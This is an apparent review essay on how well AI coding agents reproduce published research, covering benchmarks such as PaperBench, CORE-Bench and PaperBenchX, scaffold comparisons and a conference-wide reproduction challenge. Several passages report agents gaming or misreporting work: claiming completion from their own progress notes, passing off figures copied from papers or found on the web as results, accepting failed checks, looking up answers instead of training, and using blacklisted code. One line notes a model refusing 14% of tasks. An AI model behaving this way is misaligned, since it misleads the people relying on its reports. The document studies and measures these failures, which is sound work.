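| o3-mini | PaperCoder 45.1 | RePro 62.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder | PaperCoder 36.9, AutoReproduce 31.8 | HiRAS 45.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | PaperCoder 40.8, AutoReproduce 41.5 | HiRAS 57.4 |
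| GPT-4.1 | PaperCoder 68.2 | PaperCoder with added checks 78.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Basic agent 19.3, AiScientist 30.5 | ReproAgent 39.7 |

These scores are percentages on PaperBench Code-Dev. The GPT-4.1 scores come from *Enhancing Automated Paper Reproduction via Prompt-Free Collaborative Agents* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which adds two agents to PaperCoder, one to check each step against its original instructions and another to fix what was missing.

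The more elaborate system scores higher in every comparison, usually by 9 to 17 points. The winning system's developers reported each of these results, which calls for some caution, but the pattern is consistent. Changing the model makes an even bigger difference. PaperCoder scores between 36.9 and 68.2 depending on the model, and ReproAgent scores 39.7 with Gemini 3 Flash and 73.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

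### Do coding agents still need a special pipeline?

General coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code already run their own code, read the error messages and fix the bugs, which was the part of AutoReproduce that mattered most in the ablations. A researcher may now be able to reproduce a paper just by giving it to such an agent.

In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) used Codex with the GPT-5.4 model and added a "skill", a reusable package of instructions and small programs. They write that without a skill, an agent often stops after reproducing part of a paper or treats its own progress report as proof that it has finished. It may even count a figure copied from the paper as a result.

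To guard against this, the skill requires the agent to list every computational claim in the paper as a target, write down how it will judge each one before looking at the result, and record every run. A separate program then checks that each result came from a recorded run and wasn't copied from the paper. The agent can't mark the job as complete until every target has passed. If it stops early, it gets an automatic message to reopen its files and continue.

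Hans and Bilionis tried this on four papers about machine learning for physics and other dynamical systems, three times each, and didn't let the agent use the authors' code. All 12 runs finished, in 1.2 to 13 hours, and the agent matched all 158 of the targets it had set.

The agent had written both the targets and the pass marks, which makes that perfect score less impressive. For one paper, it set 8 targets in two of the runs and 25 in the third. Hans and Bilionis therefore separately checked 39 numerical results against thresholds they had fixed themselves, and 37 passed. The agent had accepted both of the results that failed. In one of them, its solution to the Schrödinger equation was off by 4.8%, when the limit was 1%.

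Thirty-seven out of 39 is still a strong result, but the papers were favourable. Three of the four date from 2016 or 2017 and describe well-known methods, so GPT-5.4 may have seen code for them in training. Much of the data needs little cleaning because it comes from public files or from equations the agent can solve itself. The agent could also use a university computing cluster with eight H100 graphics processors per machine.

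Hans and Bilionis didn't run Codex without the skill, so their study can't show whether it was necessary. Other evidence suggests that the choice of scaffold matters less with a strong model. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a test of building whole software libraries from written descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got nearly the same score (within 1%) in three general-purpose scaffolds. With the same model, ReproAgent scored 73.7 on PaperBench Code-Dev, and *DeepCode* (2025), a system with a quite different design, scored 73.5.

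The choice of agent can still matter a great deal. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), where the agents had the original code and data, Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex got 62.1%. The two products also use different models, so the scaffold may not be the cause of the difference.

Researchers keep building specialized pipelines for this task. *PaperCompiler* (2026) turns the paper into a detailed specification before writing any code. It improved on PaperCoder by 13.8% when the judge could see the original authors' code. But PaperCoder is now an old baseline, and a current coding agent with no pipeline would be a stronger one.

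Some parts of these pipelines will probably remain useful as models improve. Even a better model can't deduce an arbitrary choice that the paper never states, so searching related code should still help. Independent checks should also help, as long as agents accept results like that 4.8% error. Step-by-step planning seems easier to drop, since a strong coding agent can make its own plan.

### Single experiments, with the data prepared

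Besides the restriction to single experiments, Zhao and colleagues name one other main limit of AutoReproduce: it doesn't automate data preprocessing.

AutoReproduce's restriction to single experiments matters when it has to reproduce a whole paper. For PaperBench Code-Dev, which asks for all of a paper's experiments, AutoReproduce wrote everything at once, including the baselines, with debugging switched off. Hong and colleagues later ran it on the full version of PaperBench, where the code has to execute and the results are graded. With DeepSeek-v3.1, AutoReproduce scored 17.1% and PaperCoder 16.9%, so AutoReproduce's large lead on single experiments had disappeared. HiRAS did only slightly better at 21.5%, and most of its failures came at the execution stage, often because a reference from one file to another failed.

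The lack of automatic preprocessing affects even the single experiments. The agents were given the preprocessing code in 12 of the 13 benchmark tasks. The exception uses CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images that common software libraries can load directly. So the 94.87% execution rate and the 19.72% gap were measured on data that somebody else had already prepared. For iTransformer, the supplied code was 199 lines long and applied the easily missed scaling step by default.

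## How well do agents rerun and check research whose code is public?

When a paper's code and data are public, an agent doesn't have to write the model or, usually, the preprocessing. It only has to install the right software, find the right script, run it and read off the result, but people often fail at these steps. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists surveys from many fields, including one in finance in which 484 of 1,008 results failed to reproduce even with the code and data. Authors often don't say which software versions they used, and old software may not run on new machines.

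### From 21% to solved

Siegel and colleagues built CORE-Bench to measure how well agents rerun and check research whose code is public. They started from 5,090 "capsules" on CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code, data and software settings together for others to run. They kept 90 papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, half of them for testing, and ran the code themselves to make sure it worked. Each paper's code had to finish within 45 minutes, start from a fairly simple command and give nearly the same results every time.

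In each of the benchmark's tasks, the agent answers questions about a paper's results, such as how accurate a neural network was after ten passes through the data or what correlation appears in a plot. A task counts as solved only if every answer is right. There are three levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to look up the answers. At the middle level, it gets a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for rebuilding the paper's software environment. At the hardest, it gets the code, the data and a README file, and has to do everything else itself.

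To allow for randomness, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within

mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t is 4.30 for three runs. The accepted range extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean. That is generous when results vary, but only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that did. For the others s is zero and the range shrinks to a single number, which later caused trouble.

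An answer in this test is correct if it matches what the code produces. Siegel and colleagues didn't set out to check the numbers printed in the papers, so an agent could get a perfect score on a paper whose published results are wrong.

In 2024 the best agent solved 60% of the easiest tasks and 21% of the hardest. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in CORE-Agent, a scaffold that Siegel and colleagues had adapted for the benchmark. By late November 2025 the record on the hardest level was 51%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% on that level with CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then ran the same model in Claude Code, and it scored 78%.

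*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the benchmark's developers spent three days checking this result and found that flaws in the benchmark had caused some of the remaining failures. The grading program had rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences because it accepted only one exact value, and some questions had more than one reasonable reading. The developers regraded eight tasks by hand and dropped one whose dataset was no longer online. That raised the score to 95%, with two tasks unsolved, and they declared the benchmark solved. According to *CORE-Bench Hard*, the official leaderboard, the run cost $87, or about $2 per paper.

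Claude Code didn't help every model, as the scores before regrading show:

| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The developers weren't sure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones.

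### Mistakes and shortcuts in the benchmark

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, June 2026) reviewed the agents' logs and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks. In one, the question was about the highest value on an axis, but the answer key had the lowest. Twenty tasks, including four of those with errors, had shortcuts that let an agent answer without reproducing anything. In one of these, an agent could guess the label of the blue line in a plot from the order in which a common plotting library assigns its colours. Altogether, 31 of the 45 tasks needed editing or removal.

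The errors had made agents look worse than they were, while the shortcuts had made them look better. Nobody had noticed most of these problems earlier because weaker agents seldom got far enough to run into them.

Nadgir and colleagues fixed or removed the bad tasks and added ten new ones, leaving 39. Scores stayed near 100%. CORE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 and several versions of Codex missed only one, though CORE-Agent had up to five hours per task and the others had 45 minutes. With so few tasks, a perfect score is consistent with a true success rate as low as 91%. Results were similar on a second set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, where 12 versions of Codex scored between 84% and 100%.

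The scaffold affected scores even with a strong model. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the corrected tasks in Codex but only 51% in CORE-Agent, the scaffold in which Opus 4.6 had a perfect score. GPT-5.1 also scored about 40% higher in one version of Codex than in a later one.

### Repairing code and rewriting it

Part of the difference between scaffolds comes from what the agent does when the code crashes. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded in 95.2% of 269 attempts when they diagnosed the problem and made a targeted fix, but in only 67.8% of 59 attempts when they abandoned the original code and wrote their own. Codex made targeted fixes in 82% of cases and CORE-Agent in 49%.

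In one task, a program that trains an image or text classifier crashed because the name of its working folder was too long for the system's communication channels. Several agents found the cause, changed the number of processes that load the data, and got the right answer. In the same task, GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent ran into a different problem, a broken link to the data. It searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In another task, an agent couldn't load a software package, so it wrote a simplified calculation that skipped the preprocessing and got the wrong answer.

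The comparison probably overstates the advantage of repairs, because agents tend to rewrite code after failing to fix it. The gap was just as large on the 26 papers where some agents had repaired the code and others had rewritten it, so the difficulty of the papers alone doesn't explain it. Even a successful rewrite is a weaker result, because it can't show what the released code does.

An agent's confidence doesn't show which of its answers are wrong. Nadgir and colleagues ran five versions of Codex another five times on every task and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer. The agents were right 93% of the time, but their average confidence was 32%. They were less confident when more commands had failed, although failed commands were unrelated to whether the final answer was right. None could tell its correct answers from incorrect ones better than chance. A journal that wanted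 people to check only the doubtful reruns would need another way to identify them.

### People with and without an agent

Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised study to measure how much time an agent saves someone reproducing a paper, which benchmark scores don't show. Five people with master's degrees in data science reproduced results from 20 papers. Ten were award-winning machine-learning papers, and ten came from a collection of social science studies. The target for each paper was a single number or finding. One was the error of Informer, an earlier Transformer forecaster, on a 24-step forecast. Another was just the number of conversations in a training dataset.

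Each person attempted ten papers, five with an agent and five without, in a random order fixed in advance. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and at least one without. The agent was Codex with GPT-5.4. It could run code without asking permission, but had instructions not to change the scientific logic and to ask for help after two or three failed attempts to fix the same error. People working without the agent could search the web but couldn't use generative AI. There were 50 sessions in total, each limited to three hours.

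Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the 25 manual sessions ran into the time limit and none of the assisted ones did. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the person only started the machine and launched the agent, which did the rest. Three more needed only minor suggestions or brief input. In the other three, the person had to spell out the scope of the task at the start, the agent made major errors and had to be redirected, and the agent wasted a lot of time on the wrong approach before asking for help, respectively.

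Participants found the agent most useful for setting up software, in all 25 sessions, and for running code, in 23. The agent was also better than people working alone at getting past obstacles. It at least partly resolved 112 of the 114 problems it ran into, while people working alone left 11 of 60 unresolved. On four papers, the agent fully resolved problems with missing or broken files that the person working alone could not.

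The ratio of 2.11 compares the length of the sessions, so it includes time when the agent was working and the person was free to do something else. The saving in human attention could be much larger in the 19 sessions that ran by themselves. But a person who reproduces a paper by hand also learns how the code and data work, which the study didn't measure. Halving the time for this one task would also shorten research as a whole by much less than half.

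All five participants also helped write the study. They knew when they had the agent and may have expected it to help, which could have affected how hard they worked with or without it. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge this and published the session logs so others can check. Five people and 20 papers are too few to show whether the saving differs between fields.

The study also had no verified answers, so if an agent's number differed from the paper's, the agent could have made a mistake, or the original code might never have produced the published number. At least one attempt matched the target for eight of the ten machine-learning papers. Every result missed for one of the other two, and no attempt produced a result for the last. The study is good evidence that agents make reruns faster, at least for code that finishes within 45 minutes, but it gives much less evidence on whether the faster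 reruns were as reliable.

### Two thousand papers in 19 days

CORE-Bench consists of papers that people had already managed to rerun. Success rates were much lower on RECLAIM, another test of reruns, and in an attempt to check a whole conference's papers. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, ran a challenge to reproduce papers from ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. The agents produced 6,816 logbooks, public records of the experiments and results for each claim.

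| Result | Papers | Share of those examined |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

A paper can appear in more than one row. Many claims were neither verified nor falsified, and Abid attributes many of these cases to missing artifacts and to tests on too small a scale.

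The challenge covered papers with and without public code. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for the agents, required an agent to attempt an independent reproduction even when the authors had released nothing it could run. The agent was supposed to run at least one substantial experiment for each claim where feasible, and to label anything smaller a "toy" result.

Small tests were hard to avoid on the available budget. Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit, a total of $15,000, or less than $7 per paper examined, although people could also pay for their own computing. One logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, is based on ten maths problems. The agent tested whether a language model solved more of them when it had several attempts, as a stand-in for claims about better reasoning, and found that it didn't. The test required no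 training and no access to the model's weights, so any result could provide very little evidence about a new training method.

A much more expensive effort the same summer also found that few papers fully reproduced. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that a group called SAI reviewed all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation, the top 0.7% of submissions. SAI completed 105 reproductions. Only eight confirmed more than 80% of the paper's claims, and the median score was just under 30%. Common problems included code that wouldn't run, missing files and incomplete instructions. The article puts the median cost of fully reproducing one of these papers at about $8,900, and the cost for 17 of them at over $100,000.

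The near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench are compatible with these low rates, because an agent that is very good at running working code can still fail on a paper whose release is missing a file or whose main experiment costs more than anyone will spend to check it.

### What a verdict means

The ICML challenge organizers couldn't read thousands of logbooks, so they used an LLM judge. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) promises human review only for the winners. The two leading participants each published more than 350 logbooks, or about 19 a day, which seems like too many for anyone to have checked by hand.

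In a forum thread started by ProCreations, who came second on the leaderboard, another user went through the judge's records. The same model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook, and it had marked 405 claims from 240 papers as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. One was a mathematical result about a range of values up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested 2/3 itself and found that the result failed there. Another participant's agent tested four smaller values, found that the result held, and attributed a miss near 2/3 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both conclusions because each logbook had evidence for its own, so the user described the verdict as being about the logbook rather than the paper.

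The verdict also doesn't show how serious a problem is. In *Falsification logbook*, an agent marked all six claims of a paper about testing language models as false within a few seconds, by recalculating figures from the paper's tables without running any model. For example, the paper reported a 45% drop in performance that the agent calculated as 35%. An author would want to correct that figure, but both numbers show a drop.

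Among the more important discoveries, Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a paper whose code used a different loss function from the one in its theory, and an evaluation distorted by filler tokens. Authors have confirmed several of the findings and started on corrections. But people who reviewed the supposed falsifications found that some were wrong, and Abid concludes that such checking still needs human oversight.

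The same difficulty of interpretation comes up in economics, where leading journals have long required authors to publish their code and data. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on 4,452 of these packages from five top journals, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, or 78%. In 496 articles it also found a way to make a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy, and in 923 it added an analysis that fitted the article's own aims. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.) Because an article contains many numbers, a large share of articles can be flagged even when most individual numbers match. *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026) used an agent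 on business papers and found that the published code exactly reproduced 279 of 301 printed estimates, or 93%. If each number in an article had that chance of matching, independently of the rest, 78% of articles with 20 numbers would have at least one mismatch. The count of flagged articles is therefore weak evidence of how many have a wrong conclusion.

### Checking the code against the paper

An agent can also find problems by reading the code, which avoids most of the compute needed to run experiments. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl to do this and used it on 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers (*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*). One agent compares the paper's claims with the code, and a second pass tries to refute each problem that agent found. For about half of the problems that survive, AuditOwl also writes a small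 program that demonstrates them.

AuditOwl found 609 discrepancies, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them as medium or high in severity. Most were cases of missing code or the mismatches between paper and code that Gundersen and colleagues had warned about. Eleven machine-learning researchers checked 120 of the findings for accuracy and judged two wrong and another ten trivial. This test measured only false alarms, so AuditOwl may have missed many problems.

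Of the 100 papers, 87 had released code. AuditOwl also tried to trace each paper's results to the code that produced them, and in only 8% of papers did it find the code for every result it tried to trace. One missing script is enough for a paper to fail this test, and the agent may have overlooked some code. Still, most of these repositories seem to lack code for at least one result. An agent could run everything in such a repository correctly and still be unable to reproduce the whole paper.

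Authors could supply much of what is missing if someone told them in time. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit in which agents checked 74 figures and 59 tables for a conference. One agent checked each item, another verified the check, and people compared the new plots with those in the papers. Whenever the code ran successfully within the computing budget, the plots matched well. Running all the commands took 6.34 hours, or less than three minutes per figure or table. The agents rechecked the ten papers that had unresolved problems after the first round, and then the authors and reviewers settled what was left.

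## How well do agents rebuild a paper without its code?

The near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench depend on having the authors' code. AutoReproduce reproduced experiments without it, but only one at a time. PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues released in April 2025, is the best-known test of whether agents can reproduce a whole paper without the code.

### Twenty papers and a blacklist

PaperBench consists of 20 papers that the ICML conference selected for special presentation in 2024. They cover 12 topics, including reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and adapting large language models. Starace and colleagues give the agent each paper and an addendum in which the paper's authors clear up ambiguities and mark some parts as out of scope. Raff succeeded far more often when authors answered his emails. The addendum provides similar help, so the test is easier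 than reproducing a paper whose authors can't be reached.

The agent has to produce a repository with a script that runs the experiments and regenerates the results. It can search the web and download software and data, but it may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's reimplementation. Each paper has a blacklist of sites that host such code. A monitoring program searched the logs of 646 runs for blacklisted addresses, and Starace and colleagues gave zero to the ten runs that had used one.

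When the agent has finished, the evaluators copy its repository to a clean machine and run the script again. Only this second run counts, which makes it harder for the agent to pass off numbers copied from the paper as results. The script can take up to 12 hours, but in the 2025 tests the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, which is very little time for a whole paper's experiments.

### How a high score can hide a failure

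Few attempts get everything right, so PaperBench gives partial credit. Starace and colleagues spent several weeks on each paper's rubric, working with one of the paper's authors. Each rubric is a tree that splits the paper's overall contribution into individual contributions, then into smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements, which the agent never sees.

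The judge passes or fails each item. There are three kinds:

- A code item passes if the source code appears to implement something correctly.
- An execution item passes if the script actually ran a particular step.
- A result item passes if the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper. This can be a trend instead of an exact number, for example that removing one part of a method lowers its score in every setup.

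Each branch of the tree gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

score = Σ (weight × score below) / Σ weight

Suppose PaperBench included iTransformer, with the following small rubric. The weights are invented.

| Branch (weight) | Item | Kind | Item weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and data (4) | Write the inverted model | Code | 1 | Pass |
| | Split and scale the data | Code | 1 | Pass |
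| Traffic forecast (4) | Write the training and test code | Code | 2 | Pass |
| | Train and test the model | Execution | 1 | Pass |
| | Get an error close to 0.395 | Result | 1 | Fail |
| Ablation (2) | Write a version without the feed-forward network | Code | 2 | Pass |
| | Train and test that version | Execution | 1 | Pass |
| | Show that the error rises | Result | 1 | Fail |

The first branch scores 100% and the other two score 75% each, so the total is

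(4 × 1 + 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.75) / 10 = 0.85

This agent scores 85% without matching any results. If its script had crashed on the first line, it would also have lost the two execution items and still scored 70%.

Real rubrics have many more items and different weights, but any rubric that rewards code can produce this pattern. Starace and colleagues deliberately rewarded code because, if only results counted, agents might score close to zero for years and then improve suddenly, with no visible progress in between. The drawback is that a score of 60% doesn't mean the agent reproduced 60% of the paper's results.

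The imaginary agent above would score 100% on PaperBench Code-Dev, the cheaper variant, which grades only the code items.

### How far to trust the judge

Experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt by hand, so Starace and colleagues built an LLM judge. It grades one item at a time, first ranking the repository's files by relevance and keeping the top ten. For a code item it sees the source code but no output, and for a result item it sees the output but not the source code. The judge might therefore miss, on a result item, that a source file simply printed the paper's numbers.

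The judge's verdicts were compared, item by item, with human grades for partial reproductions of five papers. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the underlying model, the judge had an F1 score of 0.83. F1 combines the share of passed items that deserved to pass with the share of deserving items that the judge passed. Perfect agreement would give 1, and random guessing gave 0.49. The judge's accuracy was also 0.83, meaning its verdict differed from the human grade on about one item in six. The larger o1 model did almost no better, at 0.84, and cost $830 per paper instead of $66.

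For a paper with hundreds of items, an error rate of one in six distorts the overall score less than the rate suggests, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. But they don't cancel if a judge is consistently lenient or strict.

### The 2025 results

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in the main test, with an average of 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. Each model had up to 12 hours per attempt, but all except Claude often stopped early after concluding that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve.

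Starace and colleagues then tried a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which doesn't let the model stop early and prompts it to work in small steps. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude's to 16.1%, which put o1 ahead. With another 24 hours, o1 reached only 26.0%.

For comparison, eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one attempted four of the papers. Three people tried each paper, and they were assigned papers they felt confident about. They worked part-time for up to four weeks, mostly with the same type of graphics card as the agents, and could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. After the first week, only the best of the three attempts at each paper continued.

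On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, the best human attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. o1 led at first because it wrote a lot of code within an hour, but then it barely improved. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after about 24 hours.

The comparison somewhat favours the people, since it sets their best attempts against o1's average. With only three papers, the size of the gap is uncertain. More usefully, the comparison shows that capable researchers couldn't satisfy even half of the rubric in 48 hours. The papers' original code probably wouldn't get full marks either, since it is often incomplete or has bugs, as Starace and colleagues found.

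### Ninety-three percent of what?

Scores reported in 2026 look far higher. In August, Qwen, the team behind Alibaba's language models, published these results:

| Model | Score on PaperBench Code-Dev |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 64.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0 |

Qwen's own table labels the row "PaperBench", and only a note underneath explains that the models took the code-only variant. Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), a translated repost of Qwen's release notes, lists "PaperBench: 93.0" among the key results without mentioning the variant. This 93.0 is not comparable to the 41.4% that people achieved, because the people also had to run their code and match the results.

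On the same variant, o1 had scored 43.4% in 2025 and AutoReproduce 48.5%. The rise to 93.0% in 16 months is a big improvement in writing code that satisfies a judge, but some of it could come from the change of judge. Qwen used Claude Opus 4.6, while Starace and colleagues used o3-mini. A judge that wrongly failed 10% of good items would give even a perfect repository only about 90%, so scores above that suggest that Opus 4.6 is either more accurate than o3-mini or more lenient. Qwen doesn't report how often Opus 4.6 agrees with human graders.

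Systems that have taken both versions lose a great deal when the code has to run. On the full test, o1's 43.4% becomes 24.4%, and the 57.4% that HiRAS scored with DeepSeek-v3.1 becomes 21.5%. HiRAS led PaperCoder by about 17 points on code alone, but by only 5 on the full test. Starace and colleagues had already found that the two scores were only weakly related. For o1, the best-fitting line was

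full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05

with a correlation of 0.48, which means that the code-only score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. If the same line held for Qwen3.8-Max, its 93.0% would correspond to about 47% on the full test. The line was fitted to a much weaker model, and newer agents are far better at getting code to run, so the true figure could well be higher. But a code-only score can't settle the question.

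Recent scores on the full test are scarce and hard to compare. OpenAI's December 2025 safety report on GPT-5.2-Codex covers only the ten of the 20 papers that each need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. The model had no web access and beat all of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI used this and three other tests to conclude that the model was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Test conditions also vary for code-only scores. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a smaller set of papers and stopped its basic agents after an hour, whereas Qwen allowed up to 12 hours.

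Qwen also tested its model on a complete reproduction, including the training runs, of a recent paper about choosing training examples for language models. According to the notes that Tabbit reposted, Qwen3.8-Max had only the paper and some graphics processors, and in about 37 hours it built the whole pipeline and reproduced all six of the paper's main conclusions. One conclusion was that the paper's method of choosing examples beats random choice, which the model confirmed with a 7.7% gain on AIME24, a mathematics competition. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so that gain is at most two or three problems. Qwen picked this case to advertise its model, so it shows that such a reproduction is possible but doesn't show how often one succeeds.

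### Reproducing one result in other sciences

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, requires every agent to run its work, and the best agents still rarely finish. It has 93 tasks from 93 papers, nearly all of them outside machine learning, in fields including antenna design, optics, chemistry, materials science, biology and robotics. Each task covers one important claim, so it is closer in scope to a single experiment than to a whole PaperBench paper. The agent also gets a specification of what to reproduce and what evidence to deliver.

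The specialist software makes the tasks hard. To reproduce an antenna's performance, for example, an agent has to build the antenna in an electromagnetic simulator with the right geometry and connections, then check that the simulation has converged. If the agent builds the wrong antenna, the simulation can still run without errors and give believable numbers.

An expert first completed every task with the same software and limits, so each one is feasible. Agents had 4 to 72 hours, with a median of 7. Wu and colleagues then reran each submission on a clean system without internet access and graded only the evidence the rerun produced. They count a task as fully reproduced if it scores above 90%.

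| Agent's model | Average score | Tasks fully reproduced | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.0% | 11.8% | 72.1% | 69.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9.7% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 46.8% | 5.4% | 64.4% | 61.0% | 41.7% |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2.2% | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |

These are five of the ten agents in the test, including the best and the worst. GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of the 93 tasks, and no agent fully reproduced any of 71 others. (Fable 5 refused 14% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 did those in its place.)

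The last three columns divide the work into setting up the scientific model (modelling), running it (execution), and showing that the output supports the paper's claim (validation). Every agent did worst on validation. Even when an agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, it fully reproduced the result only 17% of the time. For instance, several agents simulated a smartphone antenna successfully but couldn't reproduce the performance the paper reported. These measured results follow the same pattern as the invented iTransformer rubric.

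Three of these models also appear in Qwen's table, but in the reverse order. Qwen3.8-Max was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on the code-only test and is behind both here. The two tests use different fields and scaffolds, so the reversal doesn't show that either ranking is wrong, but it suggests that a lead on the code-only test is poor evidence of a lead in getting results.

Working longer didn't reliably help. Fable 5 took about 112 steps per task and GPT-6 Astra took about 349, but their scores were nearly the same. Wu and colleagues suggest that good early decisions may matter more, since an agent that has set up the wrong experiment can spend hours refining it.

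The results vary by field, from an average of 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science, so they are only indirect evidence about machine learning, where agents work with more familiar software. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the ten systems tested, also judged the items that needed scientific interpretation. It came fourth, so any bias in its own favour wasn't enough to rank it first.

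### When developers keep the code private

Some developers describe a tool in a paper but don't release the code, because they want to sell the tool or worry about misuse. Keeping the code private protects much less if an agent can rebuild the tool from the description. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do this for AI tools used in biology. The study came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

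The researchers chose one closed-source tool for designing molecules and two open-source tools for designing proteins. The newer protein tool is much more complex than the older one. Four models each tried to rebuild each tool six times, three times with only the paper's abstract and three times with the full paper. The agents had the training data and 12 hours on one graphics card, but no internet access.

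The agents could use any method they liked, so this is a looser standard than reproduction. The score compares the new tool with the original on one main measure of one function, and 100% means the two tools performed equally well.

| Original tool | Average with the abstract | Average with the full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-source | 101% | 100% |
| Older open-source | 84.5% | 92.2% |
| Newer open-source | No clear reproduction | No clear reproduction |

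An attempt cost between $13 and $31 on average, depending on the tool. An agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because the agents were optimizing for one measure that the original developers had no special reason to maximize. On the closed-source tool, scores on that measure were also close to the maximum, so a good copy and an excellent one would score about the same.

For the most complex tool, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it looked up known answers instead of training a model, so Muthupandiyan and colleagues rightly didn't accept this as a reproduction. The other models mostly scored near zero. The developers' training code also scored zero when it had only 12 hours on the same hardware, so the time limit may explain these failures as much as the agents' lack of ability does.

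The main lesson for developers is that withholding the code may not stop others from reproducing what a tool does. Publishing only an abstract didn't help much either. It made no real difference for the closed-source tool and lowered the agents' score by about 8 points on the older open-source one. The agents always had the data, so Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend looking further into controls on data. That seems sensible, although they didn't test how agents do without it. Three tools are also too few to show which kinds of tool are safe from copying.

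### Could the models have memorised the code?

PaperBench's blacklist stops an agent from looking up the authors' code, but a model may still recall it from training, because code for almost all of the 20 papers is online. Researchers call this contamination. In 2025, Starace and colleagues thought it had most likely not affected their results because the papers were so new, but they warned that it might inflate the scores of later models.

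Those later models now exist. By August 2026 the papers were about two years old and the rubrics had been public for over a year, so a model could have seen the marking scheme as well as the code. It is unknown how much of Qwen3.8-Max's 93.0 comes from memory. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) points out that PaperBench and similar tests rely largely on papers from around 2024, and it uses newer papers for its own test of AI-written articles.

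Muthupandiyan and colleagues checked directly for memorisation by having a language model search the records of all 72 attempts for details that weren't in the material the agent had received. The model found clear signs of recall in 7 attempts and possible signs in another 17. Of these 24 attempts, 17 involved the older open-source tool, which has been public the longest and which many people have copied.

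Muthupandiyan and colleagues also measured how much of each agent's code exactly matched the original in stretches of at least 25 tokens, the short pieces a program splits code into. The highest average for any model and condition was 6.3%, so the agents weren't typing out the original from memory. Memory could still have helped in ways this measure misses. An agent that remembers one good setting may save hours of searching, and code that it remembers but rewrites in its own style won't match. They say they can't tell how much recall contributed to the scores.

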